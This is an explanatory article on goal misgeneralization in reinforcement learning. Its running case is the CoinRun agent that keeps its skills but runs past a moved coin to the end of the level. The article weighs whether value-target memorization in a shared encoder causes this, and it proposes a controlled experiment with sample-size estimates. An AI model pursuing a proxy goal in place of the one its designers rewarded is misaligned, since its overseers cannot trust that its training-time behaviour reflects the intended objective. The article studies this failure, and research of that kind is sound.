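# Does memorizing value targets contribute to goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning?

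## Value learning, shared encoders and wrongly generalized goals

In the simple platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over pits, saws and enemies, and earns a reward for touching a coin. Researchers use the game to study reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. The coin is always at the right-hand end in the standard game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Other researchers have found that a network trained to predict future reward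 tends to memorize details of its training levels. The CoinRun agent contains such a network, which shares its visual layers with the part that chooses actions. Does that memorization help produce the wrong goal, or would the agent have learned to run right anyway, because running right is easy to learn and always led to the coin in training?

### States, returns and values

A state $s_t$ is the situation of the game at time step $t$. The CoinRun agent receives only the current screen, an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and that image serves as the state. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state. After every action the game pays a reward $r_t$, which in CoinRun is 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The return from step $t$ onward is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones scaled down:

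$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Langosco and colleagues set it to 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away is worth about 9.05 and a coin 500 steps away about 6.06.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. In CoinRun it is close to 10 just before the coin, lower far away from it, and lower again in front of a saw that the agent often fails to clear. As long as the coin lies at the right-hand end, the distance to the coin and the distance to the end are nearly equal, so a model can use either to predict value perfectly on the training levels. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state, where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in state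 $s$ and then following the policy.

### PPO and its joint loss

An actor-critic agent consists of an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is a network that estimates the value function. The CoinRun experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for training, a method Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is still used for this kind of work, for example by Brown and Young (2026) to train the maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

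PPO alternates between playing and learning. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced the current version of CoinRun in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In each round of training, they ran 256 copies of a game in parallel for 256 steps each. They then trained the network on these 65,536 steps in small batches, going through the data three times before discarding it and playing again.

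The policy part of the loss compares the new policy with the one that collected the data. Let $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and let $\hat{A}_t$ be an estimate of the advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}_t = \min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big).$$

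With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of an action that turned out better than average increases its term in the objective until the action is 1.2 times as probable as before. Beyond that point, the term stays constant.

The critic learns by ordinary regression. For each state it receives a number to aim at, the value target $V_t^{\text{targ}}$, and pays the squared error. When actor and critic share parameters, Schulman and colleagues combine everything into one objective to maximize:

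$$L_t(\theta) = L^{\text{CLIP}}_t - c_1\big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t).$$

The last term is an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy somewhat random so the agent continues to explore. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the relative weights of the terms.

In the agents of Langosco and colleagues, a convolutional network (the encoder) turns the image into features that both the actor and critic networks use. The encoder therefore receives gradients from both the policy term and the value term. The value term's gradient is proportional to $(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})\,\nabla V_\theta(s_t)$, so every wrong value prediction pushes the encoder toward features that would have improved the prediction, whether or not they help the actor. Clipping does little to stop these updates from changing the policy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement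 Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping limits the incentive to change the policy but does not constrain the probability ratio itself. A value update that alters shared features can shift the policy even where the policy term has zero gradient.

The policy and value networks can either share an encoder or be kept separate. Schulman and colleagues kept them separate in their simulated robot tasks. Sharing is common with image inputs, according to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), because features learned for one objective can help the other. However, a shared encoder has to be trained on gradients that differ in scale and direction.

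The critic also influences the actor through the advantage estimates $\hat{A}_t$, which PPO computes from the critic's predictions. Giving the actor and the critic separate encoders (decoupling) removes the influence through the shared encoder but not this one.

### Three kinds of value target

Nobody can hand the critic the true value of a state, so the training method has to build a target out of the experience it has. The simplest choice is the Monte Carlo target, the discounted sum of the rewards that actually followed:

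$$V_t^{\text{MC}} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The one-step temporal-difference (TD) target uses a single real reward and fills in the rest with the critic's own prediction for the next state:

$$V_t^{\text{TD}} = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

This is bootstrapping: the critic learns partly from itself. Between the two lies the $\lambda$-return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write it with the one-step errors $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$:

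$$V_t^{\lambda} = V(s_t) + \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the TD target, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the Monte Carlo target. PPO normally uses the $\lambda$-return because everything after $V(s_t)$ in the formula is the advantage estimate, which PPO already computes for the policy term. The update holds the predictions inside a target fixed and moves the critic toward that target.

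In this example, an agent is three steps from the coin, and we set $\gamma = 0.9$ to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The agent passes through states $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, collects rewards of 0, 0 and 10, and the level ends. The critic currently predicts values of 5, 6 and 8 for the three states, all too low.

| State | Reward | Critic's prediction | Monte Carlo | One-step TD | λ-return, λ = 0.5 | λ-return, λ = 0.95 |
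|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 0 | 5 | 8.10 | 5.40 | 6.35 | 7.89 |
| $s_1$ | 0 | 6 | 9.00 | 7.20 | 8.10 | 8.91 |
| $s_2$ | 10 | 8 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

For $s_0$, the Monte Carlo target is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, and the TD target is $0 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$. The one-step errors are 0.4, 1.2 and 2, so the $\lambda$-return at $\lambda = 0.5$ is $5 + 0.4 + 0.45 \times 1.2 + 0.45^2 \times 2$, or about 6.35. The Monte Carlo target includes the coin's full discounted reward immediately. Under TD, only the target for $s_2$ includes the reward in this round, and earlier states learn about it through later updates.

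A Monte Carlo target is noisy because it depends on everything that happens afterwards, including a lucky jump or a death forty steps later. A TD target is less noisy but includes the critic's current errors.

PPO's usual setting, $\lambda = 0.95$, is nearly Monte Carlo only close to the reward, though the last column suggests that it is nearly Monte Carlo in general. A reward $k$ steps ahead enters the $\lambda$-return directly with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. With the settings of Langosco and colleagues and a coin 100 steps away, this weight is about half a percent, compared with 90 percent in a Monte Carlo target. Nearly all of a distant coin's effect on the target comes through the critic's own predictions, so the standard CoinRun agent learns from bootstrapped targets.

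The effect of bootstrapping is separate from the effect of value regression, since a critic trained on Monte Carlo targets still fits values through the same encoder. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues tried both the $\lambda$-return and the Monte Carlo target for their critic and noticed no difference in performance. Their tasks used simulated robots with low-dimensional inputs, and each task had a single fixed goal, so the result has little bearing on which features an image encoder learns.

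### Procgen and two ways of failing on new levels

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe and colleagues built at OpenAI. They argued that agents in older benchmarks kept meeting nearly identical states, which made it hard to tell a learned skill from a memorized path. In Procgen, a program generates each level from a random seed, and levels differ in layout, appearance and starting positions (*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2023). In Maze, another of the games, a mouse has to find one piece of cheese in a maze that ranges from 3×3 to 25×25 cells.

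The standard test of generalization is to train an agent on a limited set of levels, usually 500, and score it on the full range the generator can produce. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels, agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. The gap reflects failure on new levels of the same kind as the training levels. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is still at the right-hand end, but the agent reaches it less often.

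Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels, ten times the number at which the ordinary generalization gap closes, and it began to miss the coin when they moved it away from the end of the level. More levels from the same generator would not have helped, since all of them have the coin at the end. Memorization that lowers scores on fresh levels from that generator is therefore a poor explanation of the result. If memorizing value targets contributes, it must do so in an agent whose skills generalize well.

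Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this change in the kind of level in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The intended goal is the one that the reward is based on, and a proxy goal is a different goal that earned the same reward in training. A level distinguishes the two if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the intended one. Distinguishing levels make up a small share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some accepted policy pursues the proxy goal outright after the shift. The standard CoinRun set-up is roughly the case $\alpha = 0$. The theorem does not explain why a network would learn that policy when a coin-seeking one scores just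 as well, and the researchers say explicitly that they do not model inductive bias.

### Defining goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. It is hard to tell whether behaviour has a goal at all. An agent that dies, gets stuck or wanders about also earns little reward, but this is a capability failure.

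Langosco and colleagues draw the line with an idea from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. One can describe a system as a device, by listing what it does in response to each input, or as an agent, by naming what it optimizes. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device. A Go program is easier to predict as something that plays to win, even if it is a fixed table of reactions underneath. Applied to a path $\tau$ through a game, the comparison is

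$$\sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \;>\; \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The left side is the probability of the path if the system pursues a reward function $R$, averaged over candidate reward functions with prior weights $\eta(R)$. The right side is the probability of the path if the system follows fixed input-output rules $d$, averaged over candidate rules in the same way. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if, in the new setting, it earns low reward and the left side is larger on average over its paths.

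They checked the definition on scripted paths in a 20×20 grid. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 that an agent produced the path, whether the path headed for the goal's old location or its true one. For a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. The inequality separates purposeful from aimless behaviour, but only the clause about low reward separates the wrong goal from the right one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this clause has no formal definition. The omission matters little in CoinRun, where an episode's reward is either 10 or 0. Computing the inequality is infeasible for a game of that size, so Langosco and colleagues counted an agent that missed the coin and reached the end as having misgeneralized its goal, and one that died or got stuck as having failed in capability.

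Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, which they take to mean that a little further training would be enough to make it succeed. The two definitions could disagree about the agents at issue here. Suppose the encoder has stopped representing the coin except as part of the scenery at the end of a level. When the coin is moved, the agent would still run purposefully to the right and earn little reward, which meets Langosco and colleagues' definition. But if the agent needed long retraining to learn to find the moved coin, Shah and colleagues would call the same behaviour a capability failure.

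Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. The training levels must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy goal must correlate with the intended one in training but diverge from it later. They stress that these conditions are not sufficient. In their account, the outcome then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. A value loss acting on a shared encoder could be one source of this bias.

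## The hypothesis, its rival and the experiment that would separate them

Memorizing a level and running past its coin are different mistakes. The CoinRun agent's rule, "run right", works on every level the ordinary generator can produce, but it doesn't take the coin into account. Anyone who blames memorized value targets for the wrong goal therefore has to explain how memorizing individual levels would make the agent learn too little about the coin.

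### Over-specific and under-specific features

Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, name the two mistakes and give a way to measure them. They treat an agent as an encoder $\rho$, which turns images into features, followed by a decision policy $\pi$, which turns features into actions. Suppose an agent has learned in one environment and does poorly in another. Retrain the whole agent in the new environment and call the result $(\rho', \pi')$. Then go back to the old encoder, freeze it, and retrain only the decision policy on top of it, which gives $\pi''$. With $V$ as the average return in the new environment, the shortfall splits into two parts:

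$$\underbrace{V(\rho',\pi') - V(\rho,\pi'')}_{\text{recognition regret}} \;+\; \underbrace{V(\rho,\pi'') - V(\rho,\pi)}_{\text{decision regret}}$$

Recognition regret is the regret that remains when the old encoder is kept and the decision policy is allowed to adapt. If it is larger than decision regret, the features are under-specific, meaning they lack something the task needs. If decision regret is larger, the features are over-specific, meaning they contain what the task needs but also irrelevant detail that the decision policy wrongly relied on.

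Their maze experiment produced both decision regret and recognition regret. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door in one of three positions and reach a goal. In training, the colour of the key and door indicated the position (red for north, green for centre, blue for south), and in the test both were grey. An agent that saw the unaltered images had a total regret of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, of which 0.65 was decision regret. The researchers added false doors for another agent, so only the colour showed where the real one was. Its total regret was 0.84, of which 0.61 was recognition regret. An agent that saw grey keys and doors from the start had no regret. The spread around these averages was wide, so the exact split is uncertain, but the two agents clearly failed for different reasons.

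Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make a similar distinction for image classifiers. Overfitting features work on the training images but fail on new images from the same source. Shortcut features work on both and fail only when the conditions change. "Run right" is a shortcut in this sense, because it works on new levels from the training distribution. If the encoder no longer represents the coin, its representation is under-specific.

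There is some evidence that a misgeneralizing agent's features do not represent the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO agent on ordinary CoinRun and moved the coin afterwards. They then trained a second policy to decide at each step whether to hand control to an expert. Given the raw screen, this second policy called the expert in 11.4% of steps with a coin present and never without one. Given only the features in the agent's penultimate layer, it called the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the features do not capture the coin. That seems plausible, though earlier layers could still have represented it.

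Over-specific features, on the other hand, can do little damage on ordinary new levels when training uses as many levels as Langosco and colleagues did. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on the gap between training levels and new levels from the same generator:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A; L)}$$

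Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $I(Z_A;L)$ is the information that the actor's features carry about which level the agent is in, and $D$ is twice the largest possible return, which is 20 in CoinRun. $I(Z_A;L)$ cannot exceed $\ln |L|$, so with 100,000 levels the bound limits the gap to 0.3 out of a return of 10, even if the features identify every level perfectly. With 200 levels the limit is 4.6. The bound does not cover levels with a moved coin, because the generator never made them in training.

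### Three routes from value learning to the wrong goal

Value learning could still be responsible. Most directly, value gradients might train the shared encoder to represent so many features for predicting reward that it has little capacity left to represent the coin.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show where such features come from. In the Procgen game Ninja, where the goal is always to the right, they compare two levels whose opening screens call for the same action. A standard agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so the two openings have different values. The opening screen does not show how long the level is, so to predict the value, the network has to pick up something that identifies the level, for example a black background for the short one and a blue background for the long one. CoinRun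 has the same problem, because the critic must predict a value that depends on how far away the coin and the end wall are, though neither is on screen for most of a level.

However, the pressure to memorize level length may be weak. With the CoinRun agents' discount factor of 0.999, the two Ninja openings would be worth about 9.76 and 9.51. A critic that predicted the average for both would have a squared error of only 0.016 on each. Levels that differ in how often the agent dies differ much more in value, so differences in danger probably create more pressure to recognize levels than differences in length do.

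Garcin and colleagues argue that an encoder shared by the actor and critic can lack information the actor needs. In their example, an agent on an assembly line accepts or rejects parts. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, while the value depends on how many parts are left, which differs from level to level. If the critic's features contain only the minimum needed to predict value perfectly, they don't contain enough information to choose the right action. In Procgen, the researchers found that a separate actor encoder carried 20% less information about the identity of the level than a shared encoder did, and a separate critic encoder carried 35% more.

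Hüyük and colleagues reduced the number of output channels in their maze agent's encoder, starting from 64. Decision regret fell because the features had less room for irrelevant detail. But the encoder then overfitted to the colour of the key and door, recognition regret rose, and total regret did not improve. Memorized details might have a similar effect by using up part of a larger encoder. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment varied the encoder's size and not the value loss. Recognition regret also rose only slightly until 16 channels were left.

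Two things count against crowding out. The coin is an excellent predictor of reward, so a value loss could just as easily make the encoder represent it. The actor has less use for the coin in training, because the best action on an ordinary level is almost always the same with or without it. Removing value gradients could therefore make coin-seeking rarer.

The other is that a feature can dominate a representation without displacing anything. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two independent properties of a list of zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in the penultimate layer.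 Crowding out also requires the coin to disappear from the features altogether, or become too faint for the actor to learn from.

The critic could also influence the actor's goal through the advantage estimates. Suppose the critic predicts more reward the closer the agent is to the end wall. A step to the right then gets a higher advantage estimate than a step to the left, and the actor learns to move toward the wall. But the actor receives only numbers from the critic, not its features. On the training levels, a critic that tracks the coin and a critic that tracks the wall produce the same numbers, so the wrong feature can influence the actor only through errors that one critic makes and the other does not.

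Garcin and colleagues tested for this kind of transfer in PPO. They calculated the fraction of the value information in the agent's observations that the actor's encoder extracts. This fraction did not change significantly when they separated the actor's and critic's encoders, or when they gave the separate critic an extra objective that organizes its features around differences in value. They take this as evidence against transfer through advantages. However, they measured information about value in general, so they could have missed a small shift from coin to wall.

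The critic may also change which experience the agent collects. After separating the encoders, Garcin and colleagues found 37% more value information in the actor's features than in the shared ones, even though the value loss no longer trained the actor's encoder. The observations themselves had become more informative about value. They attribute this to the critic biasing the policy, through the advantages, toward experience that suits the critic's own objective, and they report that this bias generally lowers performance. The effect is limited in CoinRun. The policy does not choose the level, and every training level has the coin at the end, so no behaviour can produce an episode in which the coin is away from the wall. The critic can change only how often the agent sees the coin and in what surroundings.

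Only crowding out directly involves memorization. A critic with no level-specific features could still give the actor misleading advantages or change the experience the agent collects. Evidence for either of those routes would show that value learning matters, but not whether memorization does.

### The rival explanation: an undetermined goal and an easier feature

The rival account explains goal misgeneralization without value learning. The training levels don't determine which goal is intended, many different networks fit them equally well, and training ends at one that uses the easier feature.

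Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to go by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the locations. A convolutional network would not have learned this rule, because its design makes location hard to use. Different networks can therefore learn different rules from the same data. The researchers attribute this inductive bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimization method. A value loss could therefore contribute to an ordinary shortcut. The two explanations differ on whether it contributes noticeably in CoinRun.

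The closest parallel to coin and wall comes from image classification. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on pictures in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. They tested how well a linear classifier could read each property from the network's layers. The classifier could read colour almost perfectly but shape much less well, and in some layers shape was harder to read than before training. The same happened to texture when shape and texture each predicted the label. So a network can lose a perfectly predictive feature because another one is just as predictive, even without rewards or value targets.

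*Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers a mechanism. In its example, a network with 500 hidden units separates two classes of points in a plane. The network uses both coordinates in one arrangement, but ignores the vertical one when the points are shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate is enough. Once a feature classifies the examples correctly, those examples contribute little gradient, so other features stop developing. That analysis concerns a classification loss, but PPO's policy loss should behave similarly. When running right brings the agent to the coin on nearly every level, the advantages are close to zero on average, leaving little signal for learning about the coin.

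Running right may be an easier rule to learn than seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the intended goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) wrote a baseline policy that switches at random between running right and two diagonal moves to the right. It captured 55.5% of randomly placed coins, against 59.13% for a trained agent, which suggests that an agent needs to see little to move right. To seek the coin, the network must find an object that, as Trinh and colleagues point out, takes up very few pixels.

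The rival explanation becomes circular if "easier" just means whatever the network learned. Hermann and Lampinen avoided this by measuring how easily each feature could be decoded from the untrained network, and they found that training favored the more decodable feature. Anyone could make the same measurement for the coin and the wall in an untrained CoinRun encoder. If the coin were easier to decode, that would be evidence against the rival explanation.

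### A corridor with the coin at the end

A simplified level shows why no training loss can distinguish the two goals. The level is a corridor of cells with a wall after the last one. The agent moves one cell left or right per step, and entering the cell with the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level. Let $d_c$ be the number of steps to the coin and $d_w$ the number of steps to the last cell. In training the coin is always in the last cell, so $d_c = d_w$ in every state the agent can visit.

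Now take any function $g$ and build two critics from it, $V_c(s) = g(d_c)$ and $V_w(s) = g(d_w)$. They give the same output in every training state. This holds for a perfect $g$ and equally for the poor one that a critic has early in training. Each loss then comes out the same for both:

- The Monte Carlo loss is the sum of $(g(d_t) - G_t)^2$ over the visited states. The returns $G_t$ depend only on the rewards, and the predictions are equal.
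- The TD loss uses the target $r_t + \gamma\, g(d_{t+1})$. Both the prediction and the target depend on $g$, and they are equal for the two critics at every step. The same goes for the $\lambda$-return.
- For the policy loss, compare two actors that apply one rule to $d_c$ and to $d_w$. They assign the same probability to every action, so the ratio $\rho_t$, the clipping and the entropy bonus are equal, and so are the advantages.

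The table shows the values for a corridor whose last cell is number 7, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and both critics fully trained. When the agent is $d$ steps from its target, the value is $10 \times 0.9^{d-1}$.

| Agent's position | Coin in cell 7, both critics | Coin in cell 2, coin critic | Coin in cell 2, wall critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | 7.29 | 10.00 | 7.29 |
| Cell 4 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 8.10 |
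| Cell 5 | 9.00 | 8.10 | 9.00 |

In training, an agent in cell 4 gets a Monte Carlo target of 8.10 if it runs straight to the coin. The TD target for a step to the right is also $0.9 \times 9.00 = 8.10$, whichever critic the agent has. When the coin is in cell 2, the coin critic's values increase toward the left, while the wall critic's values increase toward the right.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar point about whole levels. Levels that do not distinguish the two goals never produce a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. In the corridor, this holds for value predictions as well as optimal policies, and for agents that are still learning.

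Value learning can therefore matter only through learning dynamics, the path training takes from random weights to a finished network. The two distances are equal, but the network computes them from different pixels and may learn one faster. An extra loss on the encoder can change which distance the network learns first and how much training signal remains for the other.

The kind of value target can also change the path that learning takes. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) compare Monte Carlo and TD updates for a critic that stores a separate value for each state. Both end at the true value function $V^\pi$, but Monte Carlo learning approaches it in a straight line, while TD learning corrects abrupt differences between successive states sooner than slow trends across a level. This is a reason to test the two targets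 separately, though it doesn't show which one favours the coin, because this critic has no encoder.

### The decisive experiment

An experiment based on the corridor argument could separate the explanations by keeping the levels fixed, with the coin always at the end, and varying only what trains the actor's encoder. No condition would include training levels that distinguish seeking the coin from going to the end, so any difference in coin-seeking would have to come from how the agents learn. Five conditions would cover the main possibilities.

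| Condition | Losses that train the actor's encoder | Critic that supplies the advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Policy loss only | Policy | Reads the actor's features but cannot change them |
| Separate encoders | Policy | Has its own encoder |
| Added Monte Carlo values | Policy and Monte Carlo value | Has its own encoder |
| Added TD values | Policy and TD value | Has its own encoder |
| Added advantages | Policy and advantage | Has its own encoder |

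In the last three conditions, the actor's encoder has an extra output that predicts values or advantages and is used only to send gradients into the encoder. The advantages for the policy loss still come from the separate critic, so the extra output does not directly change the critic's quality. An ordinary PPO agent with a shared encoder would serve as a reference.

The advantage condition follows a method by Raileanu and Fergus. They argue that an advantage should depend less than a value on how many steps remain in the level, because it is a relative measure. Predicting it would give the encoder a dense training signal that encourages less memorization. Without this condition, we could not tell whether a value loss matters because it trains the encoder to predict values or because any additional loss changes the encoder.

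The agents must also be equally good at ordinary levels, but there is reason to expect they won't be. Raileanu and Fergus warn that policy gradients are sparse and noisy, and that earlier agents with separate networks made no progress on many games, but Garcin and colleagues report better scores after separating PPO's encoders. An agent that dies early misses coins for reasons unrelated to its goal, and one that survives longer runs into more coins by accident. The comparison should therefore use copies of each agent saved when it reaches a set success rate on ordinary levels. Some agents will need more training to get there, so the comparison should be repeated at several success rates.

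Coin capture is a crude measure even then. Armstrong and colleagues' scripted baseline gets more than half of the coins without looking for any, so each agent's score should be compared with how often it would hit an invisible coin. They suggest that the trained agent's 3.63-point lead over the baseline may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. In one of their examples, the agent keeps jumping against the right wall while the coin is in view behind the agent. Levels like that one, where the agent has to turn back or leave its usual path, would be a more sensitive test than random coin placement. An agent they trained with unlabelled images from the new levels and one bit of human feedback captured 71.7% of the coins, which gives an idea of how large an effect one could hope for.

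After the behavioural test, one could freeze each agent's encoder and retrain only its decision policy on levels with moved coins, as Hüyük and colleagues did in their mazes. If the retrained agent still cannot find the coin, the encoder has lost the information needed to locate it. If the agent finds the coin easily, the encoder kept that information and the original policy did not use it, which would count against crowding out.

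If value gradients leave the encoder less able to represent the coin, agents with separate encoders should seek it more often than agents with added Monte Carlo or TD values. Added advantages should do less harm than added values. A gap between the Monte Carlo and TD conditions would show that bootstrapping matters. If both fall equally short of separate encoders, the cause is value regression in general. The rival explanation predicts that agents in all five conditions will run to the right about equally often. Agents with added values might instead seek the coin more often, which would mean that value learning protects against this failure by training the encoder to represent the coin.

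The other two routes would show up as a difference between "policy loss only" and "separate encoders". The same loss trains the actor's encoder in both, so any difference must come through the advantages or the collected experience. To tell these two apart, one can check, as Garcin and colleagues did, whether the observations changed or only what the encoder extracts from them.

None of the five conditions isolates memorization, because an ordinary value loss trains the network to learn both general and level-specific features. A further condition could isolate it by adding a random number, fixed for each level, to every Monte Carlo target. The network must recognize the level to predict this number, which is unrelated to coins or walls. If coin-seeking declines as the random numbers get larger, memorization itself does harm. If coin-seeking stays the same but tests confirm that the encoder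 has learned to recognize levels, the memorization part of the hypothesis is wrong, even if value regression matters.

### How many levels and how many training runs

Suppose one condition captures 55.5% of the coins, like the scripted baseline, and another 60.5%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of test levels per condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big(0.555 \times 0.445 + 0.605 \times 0.395\big)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}500.$$

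Testing on that many levels takes little compute. Armstrong and colleagues used 50,000, so the standard error of their agent's score is about 0.2 points.

But this calculation only shows whether two particular trained agents differ, while the hypothesis is about training methods. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds can produce agents that differ in how often they seek the coin. Testing one agent on more levels doesn't measure that variation, so each training run, rather than each level, counts as one independent observation.

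Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of coin capture between runs of the same method, in percentage points. Testing each agent on 1,500 levels adds sampling noise of about 1.3 points. To detect a difference of 5 points, each condition needs about

$$m = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\sigma^2 + 1.3^2)}{5^2}$$

runs. For $\sigma = 3$ that is 7 runs, for $\sigma = 5$ it is 17, and for $\sigma = 10$ it is 64. With few runs the true requirement is slightly higher, because one has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same data. Correcting for four planned comparisons instead of one adds roughly 40%.

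Armstrong and colleagues trained their standard agent for 200 million steps. At $\sigma = 5$, five conditions with 17 runs each would take 85 runs, or 17 billion steps, before any correction. A smaller experiment could still detect a large effect, such as a method that makes most agents seek the coin. But with three or four runs per condition, a real difference of 5 points would usually go undetected, so the experiment could not support the conclusion that value learning makes no difference.

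## Experiments that change where the reward appears in training

Several groups have changed the training levels of a game without changing the learning algorithm. Their agents often learned a different goal as a result, sometimes after a very small change to the levels.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Agents trained with other random seeds also ran past the coin after the researchers moved it.

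An agent that runs to the right touches some coins by accident because they lie in its path. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. An agent that ignored coins would miss visible and invisible ones equally often. Their agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, even though it had never seen a coin away from the wall in training. It therefore responded to coins a little, and a good explanation of its behaviour has to account for that response.

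When Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment, by contrast, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They used a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, but the policy and value outputs again shared an encoder. The results are averages over 10 training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes.

Shah and colleagues used a training set of almost 100 million levels and trained for at most 500,000 updates, so the average level could come up twice only if every update drew on about 400 complete episodes. Memorizing a level's value helps little if the level rarely comes up again, yet the agent still ran past the coin. They did not measure memorization, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that an agent can learn the wrong goal without much opportunity to memorize levels.

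The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained got 59.13% of coins, and their scripted baseline got 55.50%. This result is harder to interpret because the baseline is a script, not a test of the agent with an invisible coin. If the script ran on as many levels as the agent, the sampling error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so chance does not explain the 3.63-point lead. If the whole lead came from seeking coins, the agent would have sought out about 8% of the coins that the script missed.

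The true figure could be lower, because a trained agent dies less often and so passes more coins. It could also be higher, because the script jumps at random and may hit coins that a trained agent would run underneath. Testing with an invisible coin avoids both problems because it compares the agent with itself. The margin is therefore good evidence that the agent rarely sought the coin, but poor evidence on whether it ever did.

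Armstrong and colleagues also showed that the behaviour can change quickly. After a human picked the right reward, the agent that reached 71.7% trained on the new levels for only 100,000 steps, one two-thousandth of the original training. This fits Shah and colleagues' requirement that a misgeneralizing agent be able to achieve the intended goal after a little tuning. However, the method is proprietary, and it is unclear how much of the original encoder the final agent reused.

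### How much variety is enough

Langosco and colleagues trained additional agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with a randomly placed coin. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents ran past the coin far less often, and larger percentages reduced this behavior further.

Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. Spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to later collect coins in the left and middle parts too. The coin lay 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along with equal probability, so about two thirds of the training levels had a coin before the end, but none had one in the left or middle part.

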